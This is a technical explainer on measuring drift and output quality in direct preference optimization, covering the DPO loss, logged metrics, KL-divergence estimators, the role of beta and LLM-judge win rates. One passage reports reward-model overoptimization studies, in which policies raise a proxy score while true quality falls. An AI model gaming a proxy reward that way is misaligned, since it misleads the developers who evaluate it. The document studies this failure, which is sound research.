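# Measuring drift and output quality in direct preference optimization

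## What a direct preference optimization run records and what it leaves out

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the answer that a person or another model preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict preferences, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without either step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

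A DPO run trains the model on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand and generates no new text. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a reward model scores them. After a DPO run, the developer therefore needs separate measurements to find out how far the model has moved from its starting point (its drift) and whether its answers have improved.

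### The loss and the implicit reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes $y$ in reply to $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, which has usually already been fine-tuned on demonstrations.

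The derivation of DPO starts from the objective of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

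The second expression defines the KL divergence, the standard measure of drift. It is the average log-ratio of policy to reference probability over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The setting $\beta$ controls the penalty on drift, so a higher $\beta$ should keep the policy closer to the reference model.

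For any given reward, the best policy has a known form: $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log\left(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)\right].$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless for text. But the Bradley-Terry model, a common model of choice, makes the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their rewards. It equals $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the difference, $Z(x)$ cancels. Fitting the policy to the labels by maximum likelihood then yields the DPO loss:

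$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The implicit reward of any answer is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely.

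Two close relatives of DPO keep the margin and change the function applied to it:

- IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the squared loss $(m-1)^2$.
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss $\max(0,\, 1-m)$.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) call DPO, IPO and SLiC direct alignment algorithms in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. DPO's logistic loss always falls a little further as the margin grows, IPO penalises a margin above its target, and SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1. Comparison studies use these simplified forms. *SLiC-HF* (2023) also had a cross-entropy term to keep the policy near the fine-tuned model. The original IPO loss, as written in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), has a target of $1/(2\tau)$ for the difference between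 the log-ratios, which matches the form above when $\beta = 2\tau$. Some software passes $\tau$ under the name beta, so the same beta value can mean two different targets.

The DPO loss does not contain the KL divergence from the RLHF objective. That divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, whereas the loss uses only the two stored answers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, found that such losses still restrain the policy, but that the restraint depends on the offline dataset and generally differs from the KL penalty in the original objective.

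### What the log contains

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source implementation, lists the quantities that the software records during training and evaluation. Apart from bookkeeping such as step counts, learning rate and gradient size, they are these:

| Log entry | What the software computes |
|---|---|
| Loss | average DPO loss |
| Chosen reward, rejected reward | average of $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)$ and of $\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ |
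| Margin | average difference between the two rewards |
| Accuracy | share of pairs in which $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) > \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ |
| Log-probabilities | average of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and of $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ |
| Logits | average raw output scores on the tokens of each answer |
| Entropy | average spread of the model's next-token predictions along the stored text |
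| Token accuracy | share of tokens in the chosen answer that were the model's top guess |

The DPO guide from Thinking Machines, which runs a commercial fine-tuning service, lists the same core set: loss, accuracy, margin, and the chosen and rejected rewards. Recording these numbers takes almost no extra compute, because they come from the calculation already done for the loss. Lambert reproduces code from the original implementation in which a comment marks the implicit rewards as "used for logging only".

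The software computes every metric in the table from stored answers. It feeds $y_w$ and $y_l$ through the policy and reads off the probabilities of their tokens. Even the entropy measures the model's uncertainty at positions in these stored answers. Running the same calculation on held-out pairs tests whether the preferences carry over to new comparisons, but the held-out answers are stored text too. A developer who wants the log to cover fresh answers has to add code that generates and scores them.

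An invented example shows how the logged values relate. Let $\beta = 0.1$, Hugging Face's default, and suppose training moves the log-probability of a chosen answer from −100 to −110 and that of the rejected answer from −105 to −135. The implicit rewards are then −1 and −3, and the margin is 2. The loss on this pair is $\log(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.13$, down from $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ before the first step, when both log-ratios were zero. The pair counts as correct in the accuracy. Training went well as measured by the loss, margin and accuracy, but the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen answer than it was at the start. The log records this fall in the chosen reward but doesn't show which answers became more likely instead.

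### Proxy reward, gold reward and drift

Overoptimization occurs when further training improves the training objective while true quality stalls or falls. Observing it requires a measure of quality that is separate from the objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had such a measure at every point in their experiment. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced human raters with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for validation.

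They then optimized language models against the proxies, using a model with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. The methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Throughout, they tracked the proxy and gold scores of the resulting answers and the KL divergence from the initial policy. As the KL divergence grew, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later declined, so the decline was not visible from the proxy score alone.

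The gold model was only a model, so the experiment gives little evidence of what people would have thought of the answers. It isolates the gap between a target and an imperfect copy of that target. Its measure of drift, KL divergence, also needs careful interpretation. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Changes to a policy that have no bearing on reward can still raise the KL divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

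Of the three quantities, a DPO log lacks the gold reward and the KL divergence. It records a counterpart to the proxy reward, the implicit reward, but only on stored answers, whereas Gao and colleagues scored the policy's current outputs. Computing the implicit reward on the policy's own answers would not provide an equivalent measurement. By the definitions above, the average of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy is exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so a policy would score higher simply for having moved further from the reference.

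The missing KL divergence is easy to define, and estimating it takes only sampled answers and the two models' probabilities for them. True quality is harder to define and estimate, so the usual stand-in is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (a person or, more often, another language model) prefers the policy's answer to a fixed comparison answer. In the original DPO experiments on summarizing forum posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to the human-written one about 61 percent of the time. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues also noticed a slight decline in win rate during training on a dialogue task, but left open whether this was overoptimization.

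### Two policies with the same loss

An example from the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, small enough to compute by hand, shows how little the loss determines. One prompt has three possible answers, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The dataset holds two pairs, one with $y_1$ chosen over $y_2$ and the other with $y_2$ chosen over $y_1$. The third answer never appears in the dataset. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third.

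Since the labels conflict, the loss is lowest when both margins are zero, which happens whenever the policy makes $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally likely. Policy A has the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0). Policy B has (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998), with nearly everything on $y_3$. (The paper writes the second policy as exactly (0, 0, 1), but the log-ratios exist only if a sliver of probability remains on the first two answers.) Under either policy, the loss on each pair is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. IPO and SLiC cannot separate the two policies either, since both losses come to 1 per pair. The KL divergences do differ:

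$$\mathrm{KL}_A = 2 \times 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{1/3} = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_B \approx \log \frac{1}{1/3} = \log 3 \approx 1.10.$$

The log would also show a difference in the log-probability of each stored answer, which is −0.69 under policy A and −9.21 under policy B. A developer could see from this that probability had moved away from the stored answers, but the log doesn't record which answers gained it. Policy B is useless if $y_3$ is nonsense, and the best model available if $y_3$ is better than both stored answers. Every number in the log is the same in both cases, and so is the KL divergence of 1.10, so a judge has to read the output to tell them apart. With $y_1$ as the comparison answer, policy B's win rate would be close to 0 percent in the first case and close to 100 percent in the second.

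The example proves only that the loss allows policy B. Training on these two pairs together would not move the policy away from the reference model, because the reference model already has the minimum loss and the two gradients cancel. The problem can also occur without conflicting labels. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, considered data in which no answer occurs in more than one pair, and a policy flexible enough to set each answer's probability separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected answer goes to zero and every chosen answer keeps some probability, however small. The policy can therefore give nearly all the remaining probability to text that nobody labelled.

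Choosing $\beta$ may not determine the KL divergence of the trained policy. Lambert writes that in DPO the divergence "is set explicitly" by $\beta$, which is fair for the ideal solution of the RLHF objective with the reward given, but the stored pairs may not single out that solution. In the three-answer case, $\beta$ multiplies a difference of zero, so policies A and B tie whatever its value. In the setting that Fisch and colleagues studied, $\beta$ can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but does not change where training ends up. A larger dataset may not solve the problem either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with unlimited comparisons in which DPO learns the desired ordering, the opposite one or nothing at all, depending on how often each pair of answers occurs in the data.

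Rafailov and colleagues used a toy problem to test whether training drifts toward unlabelled answers. A small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each of three steps, so each sequence of actions stood in for an answer made of tokens. The network learned first from three demonstrations and then from a single preference pair, with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses and with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability onto sequences outside the pair, often onto just a few of them, and the trend looked similar at each $\beta$. A single preference pair is a deliberately extreme shortage of data, so the result does not show how much probability would shift to unlabelled answers in a full-sized model. When the researchers repeated the DPO run at $\beta = 0.1$ three times, the amount of probability that ended up outside the data varied between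 repeats.

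## Estimating drift by sampling from finished checkpoints

In one experiment in the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues knew the true reward and could plot it against drift during training. They trained a model to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, given only the first two to eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The reference model, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on such reviews, wrote four continuations of each opening. An existing sentiment classifier scored the four, and the scores gave six preference pairs. The classifier's score was also the true reward, so the researchers could measure it for any later continuation.

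The sweep comprised 22 training runs over several methods, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO. After every 100 steps, the researchers generated continuations of a set of test prompts with the current policy and computed the average true reward and the average KL divergence from the reference model. They plotted each checkpoint as one point on a graph of reward against KL. At a given KL, DPO achieved higher reward than the other methods, even reinforcement learning on the true reward. The comparison needed KL as well as reward because a policy can often gain reward just by moving further from the reference model.

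### The procedure

The drift half of this measurement works for any DPO run whose checkpoints the developer has kept.

1. Save the weights at regular intervals, including step zero.
2. Pick a set of held-out prompts and use the same set for every checkpoint.
3. Have each checkpoint write at least one answer per prompt, drawing every token from the model's full, unmodified distribution.
4. Run each answer through both the checkpoint and the reference model, and read off the log-probability that each gives to every token.
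5. Subtract the reference model's log-probabilities from the checkpoint's, sum over the tokens of the answer, and average over the answers.

For $N$ sampled answers $y_i$ with tokens $y_{i,t}$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})}.$$

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows the calculation in a few lines of code. A working version also has to match each token with the prediction made just before it and exclude the prompt and any padding. An easy test is to run the code at step zero, when the policy and the reference model are still identical. Every log-ratio should then be zero up to rounding, and any other value points to a bug. Saving the sampled answers lets a judge use the same ones later to measure the win rate.

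### What the implicit reward reveals about drift

The implicit reward averaged over the policy's own answers equals β times the KL divergence. A developer can therefore estimate drift with software that already computes implicit rewards, by running it on answers sampled from the policy and dividing the average reward by β.

The DPO log averages the implicit reward over stored chosen answers instead. Let $p_w(y \mid x)$ be the distribution from which the chosen answers come. Adding and subtracting $\log p_w$ inside the average gives

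$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\left[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\right] = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right].$$

If the developer trained the reference model on the chosen answers and it learned their distribution well, then $p_w \approx \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the first term on the right vanishes, and the average chosen reward is roughly $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The forward KL here averages over the reference model's answers. This situation is fairly common, since Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a reference model on the preferred answers when the model that produced them is unavailable. The average chosen reward then starts at zero and can't rise above it, however good the policy becomes.

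The chosen-answer identity fails when the reference model does not match the chosen answers, for instance because they came from a stronger model or because fine-tuning stopped early. The term $\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is then well above zero, and the policy can get a positive chosen reward by moving toward $p_w$. The identity also fails when the reference model has memorized its training answers, because it then gives them far more probability than new answers of the same kind. Using held-out pairs avoids this memorization problem.

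A different relation applies when both answers in each pair are independent samples from the reference model, as in the sentiment experiment. The labeller only decides which answer is called chosen, so the average reward over all the answers, chosen and rejected together, equals $-\beta$ times the forward KL. The average for the chosen answers alone is higher by half the mean margin. Suppose a log of held-out pairs shows an average chosen reward of −1 and an average rejected reward of −3, with β = 0.1. The forward KL would be about 10 nats if the reference model had learned the distribution of the chosen answers, but 20 if it had written both answers itself. A developer therefore needs to know where the pairs came from to convert the log into a distance.

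In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) plotted the average log-ratio of the chosen answers during training. It fell over time in all their experiments, most clearly in the offline ones. They had fine-tuned the reference model on both answers of every pair, so their setting is closer to the relation for pairs than to the chosen-answer identity. Under either, the curve would fall once the forward KL outgrows half the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers.

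### Three ways to average the same samples

The plain log-ratio is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true KL divergence, but it is noisy. The log-ratio of a single answer is negative whenever the reference model assigns that answer a higher probability than the policy does, so a small sample can produce a negative estimate even though the true KL divergence can't be negative.

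Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many software libraries follow, compared the plain estimator with two alternatives. Write $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for an answer sampled from the policy. Then

$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = (\rho - 1) - \log\rho.$$

Here $k_1$ is the plain log-ratio. The squared version, $k_2$, is never negative and varies less than $k_1$, but it is biased. To get $k_3$, Schulman added $\rho - 1$ to $k_1$. This doesn't change the mean, because $\rho$ averages 1 under the policy, since $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y) = 1$. The added term tends to be high when $k_1$ is low, which cancels some of the noise. $k_3$ is also never negative, because $\log\rho \le \rho - 1$.

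Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, while that of $k_3$ was 1.42 times. With a true KL of 0.5 nats, the ratios were 2 and 1.7, so $k_3$ had lost most of its advantage. At that distance, $k_2$ was also off by 25 percent. A DPO checkpoint can be several nats per answer away from its reference model.

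An answer of a single token makes the effect easy to compute. Let the reference model give tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and let the policy be (0.9, 0.1). The log-ratio is $\log 1.8 = 0.588$ for A and $\log 0.2 = -1.609$ for B, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.9 \times 0.588 - 0.1 \times 1.609 = 0.368.$$

The forward KL weights the same two log-ratios equally and flips the sign, which gives 0.511. Sampling A yields $k_3 = 0.143$ and sampling B yields 2.391. These also average 0.368, but their standard deviation is 0.67, slightly worse than the 0.66 of the plain log-ratio. With only two possible tokens, nobody needs to sample at all: the sum above is the exact answer and has no spread. Moving the policy closer to the reference model or further away changes the picture completely:

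| Policy | KL | Forward KL | Standard deviation of $k_1$ | Standard deviation of $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.637 | 1.614 | 0.46 | 4.47 |

In the last row, token B appears once in a hundred draws and contributes 45 nats when it does. Most small samples would not include it and would give a KL estimate of 0.19.

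*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves that the covariance between $k_1$ and the added term is minus the sum of the KL and the forward KL, so $k_3$ is less noisy than $k_1$ only if the variance of $\rho$ is below twice that sum. For the policy (0.9, 0.1), the variance is 1.78 and twice the sum is 1.76, so $k_3$ is slightly noisier. Scaling the added term by a coefficient other than 1 can reduce the noise. The best coefficient here is about 0.49, which removes the noise entirely, but estimating it for real models requires a pilot sample.

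Their own proposal carries the exact sum over to long answers. A language model writes token by token, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it picks one. The plain estimator uses only the picked token. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator, named after a theorem about replacing a random quantity by its conditional average, uses them all:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{RB}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})},$$

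where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Each inner sum is a true KL divergence between two next-token distributions, so the estimate is never negative. Some randomness remains, because the policy still has to sample the text that precedes each position. The calculation needs no extra passes through either model. Amini and colleagues wrote that the estimator was missing from the existing literature, but Tang and colleagues had already used it in 2024, with one answer to each of 256 prompts. (Their definition of the KL has the log-ratio upside down. The description of the calculation is correct.)

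Storing two probability distributions over the full vocabulary at every position can take a lot of memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes computing the sum exactly over the policy's $k$ most likely tokens and estimating the remainder from a sampled token. The resulting estimate is unbiased and has lower variance than sampling alone.

### The estimators on a DPO-trained model

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on the sentiment task from the 2023 paper. They trained a GPT-2 model with DPO on 5,000 reviews, again with four continuations and six pairs per prompt. The trained policy then wrote 4,000 answers to each of 512 prompts from the evaluation set, enough to repeat every estimate many times and measure its spread. The entries below are the mean estimate in nats, plus or minus one standard deviation:

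| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| $k_3$ | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| $k_3$ with a fitted coefficient | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact sum at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 cuts the variance by about half, so the exact sum needs roughly half as many answers as the plain estimator for the same precision. If each estimate is an average over all 512 prompts, the plain estimator's standard deviation of 0.16 corresponds to about 3.6 nats for a single answer. With 256 prompts and one answer to each, its standard error would then be about 0.23 nats on a KL of 6.76, which is small enough to tell most checkpoints apart.

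$k_3$ does badly on both the mean and the spread. It did worst on neutral prompts and on negative prompts written to work against the training. On these, the policy occasionally produced a negative review to which the reference model assigned a much higher probability than the policy did, making $\rho$ enormous. The researchers attribute the low mean of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing $\rho$. A heavy tail would also lower the mean, since a finite sample tends to miss the rare huge values that the true average depends on.

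The failure may not extend to every use of $k_3$, though. Amini and colleagues define $\rho$ as the ratio for the whole answer, which is a product over tokens. If each of a hundred tokens has a ratio of 1.1, the product is almost 14,000. Libraries often compute $k_3$ for each token and add up the results, which is also unbiased and avoids that product. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found a lower overall error for $k_3$ than for the plain estimator in a small tabular experiment, so which estimator is more accurate depends on how far apart the distributions are and on what $\rho$ covers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that $k_3$ gives biased gradients inside a training loop, even though its value is unbiased, but this doesn't affect measuring a finished checkpoint, which involves no gradients.

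One of the paper's theorems, that the exact sum at each token never has a higher variance than the plain log-ratio, is wrong. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives a counterexample with two-token answers, and the following pair of models reproduces its values. The policy starts with A or B with equal probability, while the reference model gives A one quarter and B three quarters. After A, the two models agree. After B, the policy always writes the same token, to which the reference model gives one third. Either way, the finished answer has a probability of one half under the policy and one quarter under the reference model, so the plain log-ratio is always $\log 2 = 0.69$ and has zero variance. The token-by-token sum is 0.14 after A and 1.24 after B, which average to the correct 0.69 but are each off by 0.55.

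The published proof is wrong because it treats the terms at different positions as if they came from independently drawn answers. In the counterexample, a high log-ratio on one token comes with a low one on the other, and this cancellation lowers the plain estimator's variance. On the sentiment task, the 2026 paper reproduced the reduction in variance from using the exact sum. It also shows that the exact sum equals the plain estimator plus a correction that averages zero, and that fitting the size of this correction lowers the standard deviation further, from 2.05 to 1.90 with one sample. The exact sum remains a sensible default for real models, but its variance is not guaranteed to be lower than the plain estimator's.

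Amini and colleagues also used the estimators in reinforcement learning, where the KL penalty is part of the objective. Over five repeated runs, training with the plain estimator led to widely varying rewards and KL divergences, while training with the exact sum gave consistent results. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Training with the exact sum produced 76 percent of these models, and 95 percent of those with a KL below 5.

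### Why reported KLs are hard to compare

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, reports KL divergences of 0.83 and 0.54 for two DPO runs. Next to the 6.76 of the GPT-2 model, these look tiny, but they are averages per token. Over an answer of 100 tokens, 0.83 per token adds up to 83 nats. The studies differ in other ways as well:

| Study | Unit of KL | Prompts |
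|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | sum over the answer | test set |
| Tang and colleagues | sum over the answer | 256 from the training set |
| Amini and colleagues | sum over the answer | 512 from the evaluation set |
| Kruzhilov | average per token | validation set |

The summed log-ratio grows with the length of the answer even if the policy differs from the reference model by the same amount at every token. Dividing by length removes that effect, but the result depends on whether each answer or each token gets equal weight. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens and a log-ratio of 5, and another has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 10. Averaging the two per-token figures gives 0.30, while dividing the total log-ratio of 15 by the 110 tokens gives 0.14. A cap on answer length also affects the sum, because any tokens past the cap are left out. Only the sum over complete answers is the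 KL divergence in the RLHF objective.

Sampling settings can change the result without any visible sign. Chat software often samples at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or excludes improbable tokens. If the developer samples that way but scores the answers with the unmodified models, the average is not a KL divergence for either the policy as sampled or the unmodified policy. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the manual page for a function that computes $k_3$, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution that supplies the probabilities.

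The error can be large, as the one-token example shows. With the policy (0.9, 0.1), a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of sampling A to 0.988. The plain estimator, which scores with the original probabilities, then averages 0.56 instead of 0.368. Applying the temperature to both models when scoring gives 0.63, which is a true KL divergence, but between the sharpened models rather than the original ones.

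Cutting off improbable tokens causes further problems. If the cutoff leaves only A, the policy as used is (1, 0), and its KL from the full reference model is $\log 2 = 0.69$. The plain estimator gives this value when it scores with the truncated policy. The $k_3$ estimator gives 0.19, because $\rho$ no longer averages 1 once the policy assigns zero probability to a token the reference model can write. Truncating the reference model as well can make the KL infinite, since the policy may write a token that the reference model's cutoff has removed. Sampling at temperature 1 with no cutoff avoids these problems, but the system measured then differs slightly from the one users will talk to.

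The estimate is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are chosen. A policy trained to produce positive sentiment should drift little on an opening that already praises the film, and much more on a hostile one. Drift may also be greater on training prompts, such as those of Tang and colleagues, than on new ones, because the policy was trained on them. For a fixed number of samples, drawing one answer for each of many prompts is usually better than drawing many answers for each of a few, because it also averages out the differences between prompts.

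All this matters much less within a single study. Checkpoints measured with the same prompts, settings and reference model can be ranked by KL whichever convention is used, as long as answer lengths stay similar.

### Why β is not a measurement of drift

β alone doesn't determine a checkpoint's drift, because every checkpoint of a DPO run has the same β, while the KL starts at zero and grows during training. Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of training steps along with β so that their offline policies would cover a wide range of KL.

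Even for the ideal policy of the RLHF objective, the amount of drift depends on the reward as well as on β, which sets the penalty on drift. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers and β is 0.1. If one answer's reward is higher by 0.22, the ideal policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with a KL of 0.368. If it is higher by only 0.05, the probabilities are about 0.62 and 0.38 and the KL is 0.03, twelve times smaller at the same β. In practice, drift can also vary between repeated runs. The runs that Amini and colleagues (2025) trained with the plain estimator ended at quite different KLs, even though the objective explicitly penalized drift.

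In DPO, lowering β can reduce drift, even though β is described as a drift penalty. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the HelpSteer3 preference data at four values of β, with five random seeds and the learning rate held constant. The policy barely moved at the lowest value, β = 0.0005. Drift was greatest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 nats per token, and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01.

The cause is that β also scales the training signal. Let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so that the margin is $m = \beta\Delta$. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to $\Delta$ is

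$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

which equals $-\beta/2$ at the first step. Cutting β to a tenth therefore cuts the first update to a tenth. In the experiment, the initial gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2 percent over a twentyfold range of β.

Kruzhilov models the end of training by assuming that updates become negligible once the size of this slope falls below some tolerance $\tau$, which lumps together noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ and solving gives the point where the policy stops:

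$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right) \qquad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau.$$

When $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the slope is under the tolerance from the start and the policy does not move. The distance peaks at about $\beta = 4.6\tau$ and then declines. With the experiment's estimate of $\tau$, about 0.0006, the formula predicts a $\Delta^*$ about 1.5 times as large at $\beta = 0.002$ as at $\beta = 0.01$. The measured KLs have the same ratio. This match is encouraging but not conclusive, because Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from a sweep with the same set-up, and $\Delta$ on stored pairs is a different quantity from the KL.

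These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent, which makes the effect easy to see. Most developers use AdamW, which rescales its steps and hides much of the dependence on β. Kruzhilov still found the same drop in movement at very small β with AdamW, on other data and with another type of model. Hugging Face's default β of 0.1 is far above the value at which drift peaked in these runs. Lowering β from there should increase drift, but the formula gives no fixed ratio between the two changes.

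The loss can't be used to measure drift, because it depends on β and $\Delta$ only through their product. A preference pair with β = 0.1 and $\Delta = 20$ has a loss of 0.13, and so does one with β = 0.02 and $\Delta = 100$, where the log-ratios have moved five times as far apart. Kruzhilov observed this in full training runs. When a higher learning rate made up for a lower β, some pairs of runs had almost the same training or validation loss curves, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed several-fold.

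## A language model as judge in place of human preference

DPO studies usually use a strong language model to judge whether the sampled answers have improved, because having people compare answers from every checkpoint would be slow and expensive.

### How verdicts become a win rate

For each prompt, the developer sends the judge the policy's answer and a fixed comparison answer, with an instruction that states the criterion and asks which answer is better. The win rate is the fraction of prompts for which the judge prefers the policy's answer.

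In their 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms, Rafailov and colleagues measured KL and win rate on the same 256 held-out forum posts. The policy wrote its summaries at temperature 1, and GPT-4 Turbo judged each one against the dataset's summary of the same post. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of 805 instructions, replaces the 0 or 1 for a loss or win with the judge's probability of preferring the policy's answer, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model compared with itself has a win rate of 50 percent, and that swapping the two models turns a score of 30 into 70.

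How a developer handles ties can change the win rate considerably. Suppose a policy wins on 45 of 100 prompts, loses on 35 and ties on 20. Its win rate is 56 percent if the developer drops the ties, 55 percent if a tie counts as half a win, and 45 percent if only outright wins count.

Many judges also favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. Most protocols therefore randomize the order, so the bias favors neither side on average, but it still pulls the win rate toward 50 percent. Suppose the judge always picks the second answer on a share $s$ of the prompts, and the policy wins a share $w$ of the rest on merit. With random order, the policy is expected to win half of the first group, so its expected win rate is $(1-s)w + s/2$. With $w = 0.6$ and $s = 0.4$, this is 56 percent instead of 60. If $s$ stays the same during training, the expected differences in win rate between checkpoints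 shrink by 40 percent.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging every pair in both orders and recording an inconsistent verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of calls. Counting a tie as half a win leaves the expected win rate at 56 percent but removes the noise from the coin flips. The developer also learns how large $s$ is.

### The choice of comparison answer

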